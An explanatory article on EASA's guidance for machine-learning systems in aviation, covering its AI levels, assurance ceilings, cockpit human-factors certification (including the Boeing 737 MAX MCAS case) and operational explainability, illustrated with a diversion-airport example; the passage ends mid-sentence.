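# Human factors, operational explainability and human-AI teaming in EASA's guidance on artificial intelligence

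## EASA's guidance on AI and its levels of automation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's technical rules on aviation safety, certifies aircraft and aviation equipment, and approves the organisations that design aircraft. With national authorities, it also oversees air operations, air traffic management, maintenance, training and aerodromes. Since 2021 it has published guidance on systems that contain machine learning, meaning software that gets its behaviour from training data instead of rules written by an engineer. Much of that guidance concerns the people who use these systems. A pilot or air traffic controller has to understand what such a system is proposing, share work with it, notice when it is wrong and cope when it fails.

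The applicant is the organisation that asks for approval, usually a manufacturer. The end user is the person who uses the system in operation, such as a pilot, a controller or a maintenance engineer. An objective is a numbered statement of what the applicant should achieve, with a prefix such as EXP for explainability or HF for human factors. A means of compliance is a way to show that the applicant has achieved it. For example, in Objective CO-05 of the March 2024 guidance, EASA asks the applicant to document how it collected end users' input and used it during development. The matching means of compliance is to involve end-user representatives in planning, design, validation, verification and certification, and to record their involvement. EASA calls such means "anticipated" because they outline what it expects to accept and have no formal standing yet.

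### The texts and their legal force

EASA published its first concept paper, Issue 01, in December 2021 to give applicants an early view of its likely expectations. The paper covered only Level 1, systems that assist a person. Issue 02 followed on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia. It extended the guidance to Level 2, where a system can act by itself under human oversight.

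Neither issue is binding. EASA states in the foreword to Issue 02 that the objectives are not "definitive or detailed guidance", and adds in a disclaimer that the document does not guarantee approval. However, an applicant can hardly treat an objective as optional once it is in a Special Condition or a Certification Review Item. A Special Condition is an extra requirement that EASA can impose on a design the existing rules did not foresee. A Certification Review Item is a document in which EASA and the applicant settle how to handle a novel point. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA already uses both tools to apply the concept papers to the first AI applications.

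EASA is developing binding rules separately from its guidance, in a direction set by the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, include transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that these requirements carry over into aviation rules. EASA opened rulemaking task RMT.0742 to make these changes. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 as the starting point and list seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from initial airworthiness to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

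The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. An NPA is a draft for public comment and has no legal force. This one proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which EASA could later adopt by its own decision, whereas changing the regulations requires action by the European Commission. The specifications are generic, and EASA told the training magazine publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that a second NPA will link them to the existing aviation regulations. Until then, an applicant for a type certificate would presumably find no rule in its own field that refers to them.

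EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3, where a system operates with little or no human involvement. It also covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from an explicit base of knowledge). EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper under its current AI roadmap. It is a draft of a non-binding paper, so it carries the least weight of the four.

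Issue 02 is still the latest finished text. On 10 September 2026 Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments on the first NPA had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. On 5 December EASA's consultation page offered only the proposed version of Issue 03. There is no sign of a decision on the first NPA or of the second NPA, which EASA had planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

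### From explainability to human factors

EASA arranges its guidance in four building blocks. Trustworthiness analysis, which applies in full to every system, requires the applicant to describe the application and its users, then assess safety, security and ethics. AI assurance concerns the engineering of the system, above all the quality of the training data and how well the trained model performs on new data. Human factors for AI concerns the people who use the system. AI safety risk mitigation covers the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain how the trained model works. The depth of work under the last three depends on the AI level and how dangerous a failure would be.

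The human-factors block began as "AI explainability", by which EASA means the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. While preparing Issue 01, the agency found that this information had two audiences with rather different needs. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators want to see inside the model to find causal links between input and output, bias in the data, and regions of the input where performance is poor. A pilot wants to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done, and most of the engineers' detail would be useless for that.

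EASA therefore split explainability in two. Development explainability, for engineers and investigators, moved into AI assurance. Operational explainability, for the end user, stayed where it was, but EASA added other topics alongside it when writing the objectives for Level 2. When a system can act, explanations alone don't settle who does which task, how the user and the system communicate, or what happens after a mistake. Issue 02 groups operational explainability with human-AI teaming, interface style, error management and failure management under the new title "human factors for AI".

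That title may be changing. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of Proposed Issue 03, gives the name of the block as "human-centred design". According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary written for drone operators, the same phrase heads specification DS.AI.170 in the NPA, which covers operational explainability, shared situational awareness, dynamic task allocation and error management. Issue 02 already covered all four, so the change seems to be mostly in the name, but both accounts are second-hand and neither settles whether individual objectives changed. EASA also still uses the older wording. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists "human oversight and human factors" as one of its themes.

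### The AI levels

The AI level of a system depends on how it divides decisions and authority with the end user. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. It based the scheme on a model published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, which separates four functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Issue 02 starts at Level 1A. Level 0 appears in EASA's conference paper and, according to mefby, in Proposed Issue 03. It differs from Level 1 only in that no end user deals with the system directly.

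| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example | New human-factors objectives in Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | No direct end user | Background analysis of sensor data that no crew member sees | Level absent from Issue 02 |
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports the user in acquiring or analysing information | Full | Weather radar with an AI-enhanced picture | None |
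| 1B: human assistance | Supports the user in choosing between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends | Operational explainability |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically, with the user directing its decisions | Full | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for approach | Explainability and teaming |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision, and can redivide tasks with the user | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in a reduced crew | Explainability and teaming |
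| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it when safety requires | Limited, upon alerting | A drone fleet whose operator ends one flight after an alert | Level outside Issue 02 |
| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A delivery drone that nobody supervises | Level outside Issue 02 |

The examples for Levels 1B to 3A come from EASA. The weather radar example is from 120magl and the sensor analysis example is adapted from mefby, while the delivery drone example only illustrates the definition.

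At Level 1A, EASA relies on existing human-factors rules, such as CS 25.1302 for flight-deck equipment. This boundary is debatable because EASA counts prediction as augmentation, and one of the use cases in Issue 02 is a machine-learning forecast of how fast an aircraft will climb or descend. A controller who relies on such a forecast to keep two aircraft apart has at least as much reason to ask how it was produced as a pilot looking at a suggested radio frequency.

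An applicant classifies the system once, by its highest capability. The level then stays fixed, whereas in many automation schemes it can change with the phase of flight or after a failure. For example, an assistant that gives advice for most of the flight and acts automatically only on approach is a Level 2 system throughout. The applicant should consider the high-level tasks that the user shares with the system rather than its individual low-level functions, because one that nobody is meant to supervise could put the whole system at too high a level. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

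Classification is quite likely to be in doubt at the boundary between Levels 1B and 2A. In the overview chapter of Issue 02, EASA states that the end user carries out all actions at Level 1. However, a note in the detailed guidance permits automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. The same guidance also places at Level 2A a system that automatically carries out a course of action the user has chosen. If the pilot accepts the suggested frequency and the radio then tunes itself, the system is 1B according to the note but 2A according to the later passage. One way to reconcile the two is to check which part of the system does the tuning, since only the part that contains machine learning counts towards the level. If a conventional radio unit does it, 1B seems right. Otherwise the rule about doubt points to 2A, and the teaming objectives apply even to this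 very modest function.

EASA's terms for Level 2 are also changing. In Issue 02, "human-AI teaming" means both cooperation and collaboration. EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" in its announcement of the new issue, and mefby reports that Proposed Issue 03 keeps "teaming" only for 2B.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a deeper objection to the scheme. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority, and it warned against any framework that people could read as granting AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical contexts. Level 2B is hard to read otherwise, since the end user's authority there is partial by definition. EASA maintains in Issue 02 that the end user at Level 2 keeps full oversight, can override the system at any time and remains accountable, as today.

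### How critical an AI function may be

Aviation uses assurance levels, which are separate from the AI level, to set how rigorously a developer must work based on how much harm a failure could do. For airborne equipment, they run from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no safety effect). Air traffic management has its own scale for software, with 1 as the most demanding level.

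In Issue 02, EASA sets an initial limit on the assurance level of items in the "AI/ML constituent", the bounded group of hardware and software that contains the trained model and the processing just before and after it. If the model comes from supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, no item in the constituent may be at level A or B, or at software level 1 or 2 in air traffic management, so the highest level for an airborne item is C. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, EASA will accept only level D, or software level 4. In both cases the applicant must freeze the model at approval, which rules out systems that continue learning in service, whatever their criticality.

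EASA's reasons are that there is little operating experience with the guidance and that the agency cannot yet offer any anticipated means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The guidance is even less developed for unsupervised learning, for instance on Objective LM-04, which is to provide a quantified bound on how far the model's performance may fall on unseen data.

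In conventional design, an engineer can sometimes divide a critical function between independent items and develop some of them to a lower level than the function as a whole. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside an AI/ML constituent, so developers cannot use it to get round the ceiling.

The assurance level often depends on an assumption about how the person using the system will behave. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an American example, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude. It is at level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. That reasoning holds as long as pilots catch bad suggestions. If they tend to accept whatever appears on the display, an error could have worse consequences than the classification allows for. Evidence about human behaviour then bears on whether the system is under the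 ceiling.

The later drafts keep a limit but change its terms. 120magl reports that the NPA excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and also excludes hybrid AI, which combines several techniques, where the safety impact is high. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would let an applicant lower the required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set minimum. This would depart from traditional certification, which considers what happens when a system fails but gives no credit for the accidents it might prevent.

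## How cockpit design for human error was certified before AI

Since 2007, EASA's code for large aeroplanes has included CS 25.1302, a certification specification on whether pilots can use their equipment safely and manage the errors they make with it. In Issue 02 of its AI guidance, EASA treats this specification as a sound first framework for Level 1 systems and as a base for extra requirements at Level 2. The specification has fewer than 300 words, and its acceptable means of compliance, AMC 25.1302, is many times longer. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains both texts.

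### Why EASA added the rule

Before 2007 the code had rules for particular items, such as the direction a control should move, and a general rule that equipment must suit its intended function. It gave applicants little or no guidance on crew limitations and errors, although accident analyses had identified crew performance and error as significant factors in most accidents to large aeroplanes. The older rules had also fallen behind the technology. For example, a rule about the position of a lever was little help with a function that the pilot reaches through a menu and a cursor. Some automation in service had confused crews because its logic was too complex or because it changed mode unexpectedly.

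In the past, certification authorities sometimes accepted design features known to contribute to error because they expected training or procedures to address the risk. EASA now considers this inappropriate in many cases, but it does not want to rely on equipment alone either. For example, a pilot misunderstanding a controller's clearance does not mean that every aeroplane needs a system for receiving clearances as text.

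The rule came out of a working group that reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in June 2004. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) adopted a US version, § 25.1302, which took effect on 2 July 2013. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), is meant to match the European AMC. EASA has since added equivalents for helicopters, and applies similar special conditions to gas airships and to aircraft that take off and land vertically.

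### What the four paragraphs require

CS 25.1302 covers equipment that pilots use from their normal seats to operate the aeroplane, which excludes items such as maintenance controls. The applicant must show that qualified crews trained on the equipment can do their tasks safely with each item, both alone and in combination with the others. Two altitude displays that are each clear might still fail this requirement together if they can show different altitudes and the crew can't tell which is right.

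Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information the crew needs for its tasks. EASA concedes that this may seem obvious, but it had reviewed the code and found no other rule that required this.

Paragraph (b) requires controls and information to be clear and unambiguous, with a precision that suits the task. Too much precision can make a display hard to read or suggest that the pilot should fly more exactly than necessary. Access must fit the urgency, frequency and duration of the task, so the crew should not have to go through three menus to reach an emergency control. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be able to see how their actions have affected the aeroplane.

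Under paragraph (c), the equipment's "operationally relevant behaviour" must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. EASA explains that a qualified crew should be able to know what the system is doing and why. Pilots need to be able to anticipate how it will respond to their actions or to a change in the situation, but they neither know nor need to know much of its internal logic.

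Paragraph (d) starts from the fact that good crews with good equipment still make errors. To the extent practicable, the equipment must enable them to manage those errors. The applicant can meet this requirement in several ways:

- The crew can detect the error, recover from it, or both.
- The effects are evident to the crew, and the aeroplane can still fly and land safely.
- The design discourages the error, for instance with a guard over a switch, or prevents its effects through system logic or redundancy.

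EASA says these are broadly in order of preference, and prevention does not come first. It warns that too many protections can stop pilots from using their judgement in situations the designer did not foresee, and that crews may find inventive ways round a protection that becomes a nuisance.

Paragraph (d) covers only errors that can reasonably be expected in service, meaning those already seen with comparable equipment and those predictable from general knowledge of human performance. It assumes good faith, so the designer need not allow for sabotage or obvious disregard for safety. A deliberate departure from procedure can still be in good faith, for instance when the procedure doesn't fit the controls. The paragraph excludes errors of skill in flying the aeroplane by hand because other rules deal with handling. "Practicable" allows for both cost and operational sense. For example, an engine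 shutdown control with so many guards that the crew can't use it in time would be worse than one with few.

### One autopilot selector, from plan to test

EASA briefly mentions a selector that could set either a vertical speed or a flight path angle. Suppose its window shows only two digits, so "30" can mean a descent rate of 3,000 feet per minute or a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft on a 3-degree path descends at about 800 feet per minute. A pilot who wants the angle but has left the selector in vertical-speed mode would descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

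The applicant first states what the selector is for and what the crew must do with it. EASA wants this statement to be specific, and gives "enhance situation awareness" as an example that needs further explanation. For the selector, the applicant would say that the pilot chooses a mode, sets a value and checks that the autopilot follows it. The applicant would also list the other information it assumes the pilot uses, such as the altitude and the mode shown on the main display.

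In the next step, scoping, the applicant and EASA agree on how much scrutiny the feature needs. They consider its integration, complexity and novelty. Integration is the extent to which systems that affect the crew's work depend on each other. Complexity is judged from the pilot's side, for instance by how many pieces of information the pilot has to use. Novelty covers new technology, new ways of interacting with it, unusual procedures, and new uses of old systems that change the crew's tasks. A feature that is both novel and complex gets more scrutiny than one that is only novel. The selector might not be novel, but EASA gives a knob with several modes as an example of a complex control, and this one is tied to the autopilot and the displays.

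The applicant then lists the applicable requirements and proposes a way to show compliance with each, and this list becomes part of a certification plan. If EASA agrees in advance to accept a simulator session as evidence, the session counts for "certification credit". Where general and specific guidance conflict, the specific guidance takes precedence, so for the selector the applicant would also have to consult the separate AMC on autopilots.

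The design guidance has four main topics, and the selector raises questions under all of them:

- On controls, the pilot should be able to identify the selector's current function quickly and accurately. Colour is usually not enough by itself.
- On information, the two-digit window is a poor choice. Showing the unit and a decimal point would help, as would using the same format on the main display.
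- On system behaviour, the displays should let the crew see what the automation is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. If the autopilot changes mode without a command, the crew must have enough indication to notice.
- On error management, the aeroplane can't issue an alert for "wrong mode", because it has no way of knowing which mode the pilot wanted. The crew has to notice the target value or the rate of descent. A terrain warning may catch the error later, but that is a poor substitute for a clear window.

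A separate part of the AMC deals with integration across the flight deck, including consistency between displays and the combined effect on workload.

EASA describes five kinds of evidence. The entries for the selector are illustrations.

| Method | What the applicant does | Possible use for the selector | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | Compares the design with an approved one | Cites an earlier aeroplane with the same selector | Two approved features may be incompatible on one flight deck |
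| Design description | Supplies drawings, a description of the layout or a design philosophy | Shows the labels, window and mode indications | Usually needs support from another method |
| Calculation or analysis | Studies the design on paper, without users handling it | Traces every mode change and how the crew would see it | EASA may ask for proof that the technique is valid |
| Evaluation | Runs trials in a mock-up, laboratory, simulator or aeroplane that need not match the final design | Has pilots fly approaches with late changes of plan | Depends on how realistic the equipment and tasks are |
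| Test | Runs similar trials on equipment that conforms to the design, normally with EASA present | Confirms the result in a conforming simulator or in flight | Flight gives the least control over conditions |

The more novel, complex and integrated a feature is, the stronger the evidence should be. For a new way of managing displays, analysis alone isn't enough, and EASA asks for simulation of typical operations. For the selector, a statement of similarity would be weak evidence if pilots had already confused the two modes on the earlier aeroplane, because EASA expects applicants to identify known errors with similar equipment and show what they did about them.

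### No figure for human error

Certification uses numerical probabilities for equipment failures, but nothing in this process requires the applicant to show that pilots will choose the wrong mode less than once in a given number of flights. EASA's reason is that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors, or all the sequences of events they may be part of. An applicant may try a quantitative approach, but must first establish that it is valid. EASA also wants the assessment of crew error kept separate from the system safety assessment, which analyses what happens when equipment fails.

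EASA also sets no maximum error rate for simulator trials, and the results need interpretation. If no pilot makes a mistake with the selector, the scenarios may have been too easy. Mistakes by several pilots may be due to bad design, unrealistically hard scenarios or too little training.

This leaves much to judgement, and manufacturers said so when the FAA proposed its version. Cessna, which makes business jets and light aircraft, expected "highly subjective criteria" to cause disagreement between agencies and even between offices of the same agency. The FAA replied that the lack of criteria had led to disagreement, and that methods would improve with experience. The avionics maker Garmin claimed that very few applicants had truly complied with the European rule. It pointed out that most projects modify an existing aircraft and often don't have to meet the latest requirements. None of the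 commenters opposed the rule itself.

The case against quantifying human error may also be weaker than it was. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry that found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought it likely that more rigorous, validated ways to assess how well a design tolerates error had appeared since, but was concerned that certification still did not routinely require them.

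### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software pushes the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. A high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

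Boeing had considered unintended activation and rated it "major" in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy control forces and, if necessary, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

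The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel of aviation authorities and NASA, reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes an assumption that pilots would take one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so on that assumption it would move the stabiliser only a little over one degree before the pilot intervened. The panel found no studies to support the four seconds. The three-second figure dates back decades, to a time when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they were expecting the event.

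Boeing did test pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the sensor failure that caused it. In the real flights, the same false reading also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Unlike the pilots in the simulator, who had one problem to recognise, the airline crews had to work out which of several was the most urgent.

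Three crews faced this failure and responded differently. On the Lion Air aeroplane's previous flight, the captain switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. That crew completed the flight with manual trim. The next day's crew used their trim switches against more than 20 nose-down inputs in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim while the aeroplane was still out of trim and the controls were heavy. Flight data suggest that the trim was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS made its last input. The NTSB concluded that none of the three responses matched Boeing's assumptions, and that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts affect a pilot's response.

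Although § 25.1302 applied to the whole aeroplane, JATR found that it had been only partly applied. Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply, and nobody designed human-factors test cases for it. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version. JATR disagreed, citing important differences in function and implementation. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds without updating the system safety assessment.

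The rules for modified aircraft widened the gap by focusing attention on what has changed and what the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so they fell outside that description, even though MCAS now depended on them. Garmin had described something similar in its comments on the FAA's proposal in 2011, although its concern was the cost of compliance.

MCAS never went through the CS 25.1302 process, so the case doesn't show that the rule failed. But the process might not have caught the problem. The European AMC excludes "automatic systems", which need little or no human interaction, from its guidance on system behaviour, and gives yaw dampers as an example. MCAS worked in the background and pilots never selected it, so an applicant could have argued that it was also an automatic system. The counter-argument is that safety depended on the crew stepping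 in when MCAS went wrong, which is the sort of task the rule is about.

The deeper problem seems to be the split between the two kinds of analysis. Under CS 25.1302, EASA declines to assign a probability to human error because nobody can estimate it reliably. Yet the hazard rating in the MCAS safety assessment depended on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly and promptly. The Collins altitude adviser, which has a low assurance level, depends on the pilot in a similar way.

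The FAA lifted its grounding order on the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, and EASA cleared the aeroplane in January 2021. EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes how the agency widened its review from MCAS to the entire flight control system and treated human factors as critical. EASA required new software, wiring changes, maintenance checks and revised manuals, according to Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (2021). Every MAX pilot also had to complete special training, including simulator sessions. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Boeing also agreed to make the aeroplane more resilient to sensor failures and to carry out a further human-factors assessment of its crew alerts within a year.

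The investigators had asked for more general reforms. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and the FAA to develop tools for checking assumptions about pilots. JATR called for response times based on scientific studies, more human-factors specialists at the FAA and clearer guidance on applying § 25.1302 to modified aircraft. EASA did not immediately rewrite CS 25.1302 in response. The text still carried its 2007 amendment mark after the agency had amended neighbouring rules in 2021.

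### Air traffic management has no equivalent

Air traffic controllers' equipment is regulated differently from cockpits. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 sets common requirements for air traffic management and air navigation services, but according to EASA, as of March 2024 it had none on human factors in the design of equipment or the introduction of new technology. Its provisions on fatigue, stress, rostering and psychoactive substances concern the controller's condition, and EASA says they can't serve as the basis for human-factors requirements on AI.

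In air traffic control, the nearest equivalent to CS 25.1302 is a rule on changes to the "functional system", meaning the equipment, procedures and people that together provide the service. A safety assessment must cover all three if the change affects them. The assessment can therefore include controllers, but it addresses safety and not necessarily human factors. For a new display that warns of aircraft on converging paths, it might well cover what happens if a controller misses a warning. But no provision like CS 25.1302 requires anyone to show that the display behaves predictably, or that controllers can detect and correct their own mistakes when using it.

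EASA therefore refers applicants to existing methods. One is the Human Performance Assessment Process, published in 2018 by SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. Another is the second version of the Human Factors Case from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation for air navigation in Europe. Applicants can use these methods to structure their work, but there is still no general human-factors rule for air traffic controllers' tools to which EASA could attach the new objectives. Applicants with AI tools for pilots can build on an established rule and its accepted methods.

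## Operational explainability: what the user must be told, how fully and when

CS 25.1302 already requires equipment to behave predictably enough for a qualified crew to know what it is doing and why. Pilots can work out the reason with most conventional automation because engineers wrote its rules and training covers the important ones, but nobody wrote the rules inside a trained model. EASA expects that as AI systems take over more of the work, users will become less aware of the logic behind the results and find the systems harder to work with. It therefore wants systems from Level 1B upwards to supply explanations. Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-19 of Issue 02 cover the content, detail, timing and validity of these explanations, as well as warnings that the system may be unreliable.

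### Explanations for users and for engineers

Operational explainability means telling end users how the system reached its result. "Operational" covers any use of the system, so these users include maintenance engineers and control-room supervisors as well as pilots and controllers. They need to decide whether to act on a result and may have only seconds to do so.

Development explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who can spend weeks on a single result. EASA wants it to help show, among other things, that the model has no unintended behaviour. An engineer might study the whole model, for instance by finding which images most strongly activate part of a network. An investigator might study one output with a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

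Applicants may reuse these methods for end users, and EASA thinks explanations of single outputs can be simple enough for people without AI expertise. Simplifying them may take some work. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a review of 48 articles, concluded that most general-purpose methods for explaining single outputs give far more detail than an end user needs.

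*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) attributes three kinds of explainability to EASA, including a separate kind for governance and maintenance after operation, whereas Issue 02 combines that kind with development explainability. According to mefby, proposed Issue 03 keeps the division between explainability for end users and for engineers.

Transparency is a looser term. In Issue 02, EASA mostly uses it for how far people can see into the trained model. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA pairs it with explainability and includes information about the system's purpose, limits and assumptions. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) calls a system transparent if people can tell both how and why it makes its decisions. A system can be open to inspection without explaining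 anything to a pilot, for example if it only lists every weight in its neural network on a screen.

An explanation also differs from a status display and an alert. A status display gives the current state of the aircraft or system, such as the flap setting. An alert draws attention to something the crew needs to know or act on. An explanation gives the reason for a result. The same message can be an alert or an explanation, depending on the situation. "Storm approaching Northfield" is an alert if the crew is already heading there, and an explanation if the system is recommending another destination.

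### An engine failure and three airports

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. The pilots are responsible for choosing the airport, and EASA lists an assistant that proposes one as an example of Level 1B. When Dao (2015) evaluated an airport recommender, pilots found it helpful under high workload but not very transparent, and asked for better explanations.

In the hypothetical example used here, a twin-engine airliner loses one engine in the cruise. It covers about five nautical miles a minute and can reach three airports.

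| Airport | Distance | Flying time | Runway left after stopping | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 90 nautical miles | 18 minutes | 150 metres | Wet runway; thunderstorm due in about 20 minutes |
| Eastport | 130 nautical miles | 26 minutes | 1,300 metres | Dry and clear |
| Southam | 210 nautical miles | 42 minutes | 1,500 metres | Dry and clear; the airline's maintenance base |

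The assistant recommends Eastport. A machine-learning model ranks the airports, while conventional software calculates the landing distances.

### What an explanation should contain

Under Objective EXP-10, the applicant considers the need for explanation separately for each output that matters to the user's tasks. If the assistant displays flying times, the crew can check them against the flight management computer, so the times may need no explanation. The assistant's recommendation does need one, because it combines several factors and the crew can't see how much each one counted.

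Under Objective EXP-11, explanations should be clear and unambiguous. Users should perceive them correctly, understand them in the context of the task and be able to act on them. A short explanation such as "Northfield: runway" could mean that the runway is closed, wet or too short. A crew might still land on a wet runway, but not on a closed one.

Objective EXP-12 concerns relevance. For EASA, an explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. "Eastport 0.87, Northfield 0.61" would fail because the crew has nothing to compare the scores with. "Northfield's runway is wet" would pass. If the tower has just told the crew that the runway is dry, they know the recommendation depends on old information and can reject it.

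EASA suggests six things that an explanation might contain. The entries for the diversion are illustrations.

| Suggested content | What it means | In the diversion case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the decision or action is meant to achieve | Land as soon as possible with a safe runway margin |
| Historical perspective | The assumptions and context of the model's training | The model learnt from simulated diversions after single failures |
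| Usual way of reasoning | The logic, or the steps and the weight of each factor | Runway margin counted for more than eight minutes of flying |
| Contextual elements | The facts of the situation that the system took into account | One engine out, wet runway, approaching storm |
| Strategic aspects | Any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk | The ranking ignores the cost of repairs away from base |
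| Sources | Where the data came from | Northfield's weather comes from a report 25 minutes old |

The items are optional, and not all of them belong on a cockpit display. The model's training history, for instance, would be better covered in a course than shown during an emergency. The choice also depends on the user. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) cites the guidance on EXP-12 to support displaying AI agents' plans as the strips that controllers already know, so that people can assess them much as they would a trainee's.

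The list omits a useful item, a comparison of the recommended option with the alternatives. According to the research that Theis and colleagues reviewed, people generally understand explanations best when they compare one result with another. A crew with an engine out would obviously ask why they should fly past the nearest airport to reach Eastport, and a list of Eastport's advantages doesn't answer that question.

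### Reasons that pilots have no words for

A model's real reasons may not match any concept that pilots use. Suppose it has learnt to mark an airport down for a particular combination of temperature, wind direction and time of day. In the training data, crews often had to abandon their landings in those conditions, but pilots have no name for the pattern and no engineer has found the cause. The designer has several options:

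- Translate the pattern into the nearest familiar idea, such as "gusty approach". The crew would understand this, but it may be false, and Objective EXP-17 is that explanations should be valid.
- Tell the crew that the model has found an unexplained pattern. This is true, but it gives them almost nothing with which to judge the recommendation.
- Use a model that people can read. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* compares a neural network with systems that choose an emergency airport through explicit IF–THEN rules. Its 7,140 scenarios come from an expanded survey of professional pilots. The drawback is that a readable model may miss useful patterns that its rules can't express.
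- Justify the airport independently, for instance with the landing distances from the conventional software. The crew can check these facts, but they don't show how the model made its choice.

The last option shows that EASA's definition of an explanation does not fully match the purpose of one. EASA defines an explanation in terms of how the system reached its result, but EXP-12 concerns whether the result is appropriate, which a crew can often judge from the landing distances and the weather alone. If those facts favour Eastport, an independent justification may be good enough. If they favour Northfield and only the unexplained pattern favours Eastport, the assistant has no honest explanation that the crew could use, and it would probably be better to withhold the recommendation.

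Translation is safer when the software already works with the user's concepts. Procter and colleagues describe an experimental air traffic control agent, Falcon, that highlights "relevant aircraft", those that constrain the plan for a chosen aircraft. Controllers think in the same terms, and Falcon actually optimises the plans of those aircraft together.

### How much detail

Under Objective EXP-13, the applicant should set the amount of detail in an explanation, which EASA calls the level of abstraction, according to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. More detail can improve understanding, but it takes mental effort to absorb and can slow the crew down when time is short. With too little detail, the crew may not understand the recommendation, which also makes the system harder to work with.

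A crew that is still dealing with the failed engine might have ten seconds for the assistant. Its display could read:

> EASTPORT, 26 min. Long dry runway. Northfield is closer but wet, with 150 m to spare and a storm on arrival.

That is about half of what an adult normally reads in ten seconds, which leaves some time to think. With five minutes, the same crew could use a fuller version:

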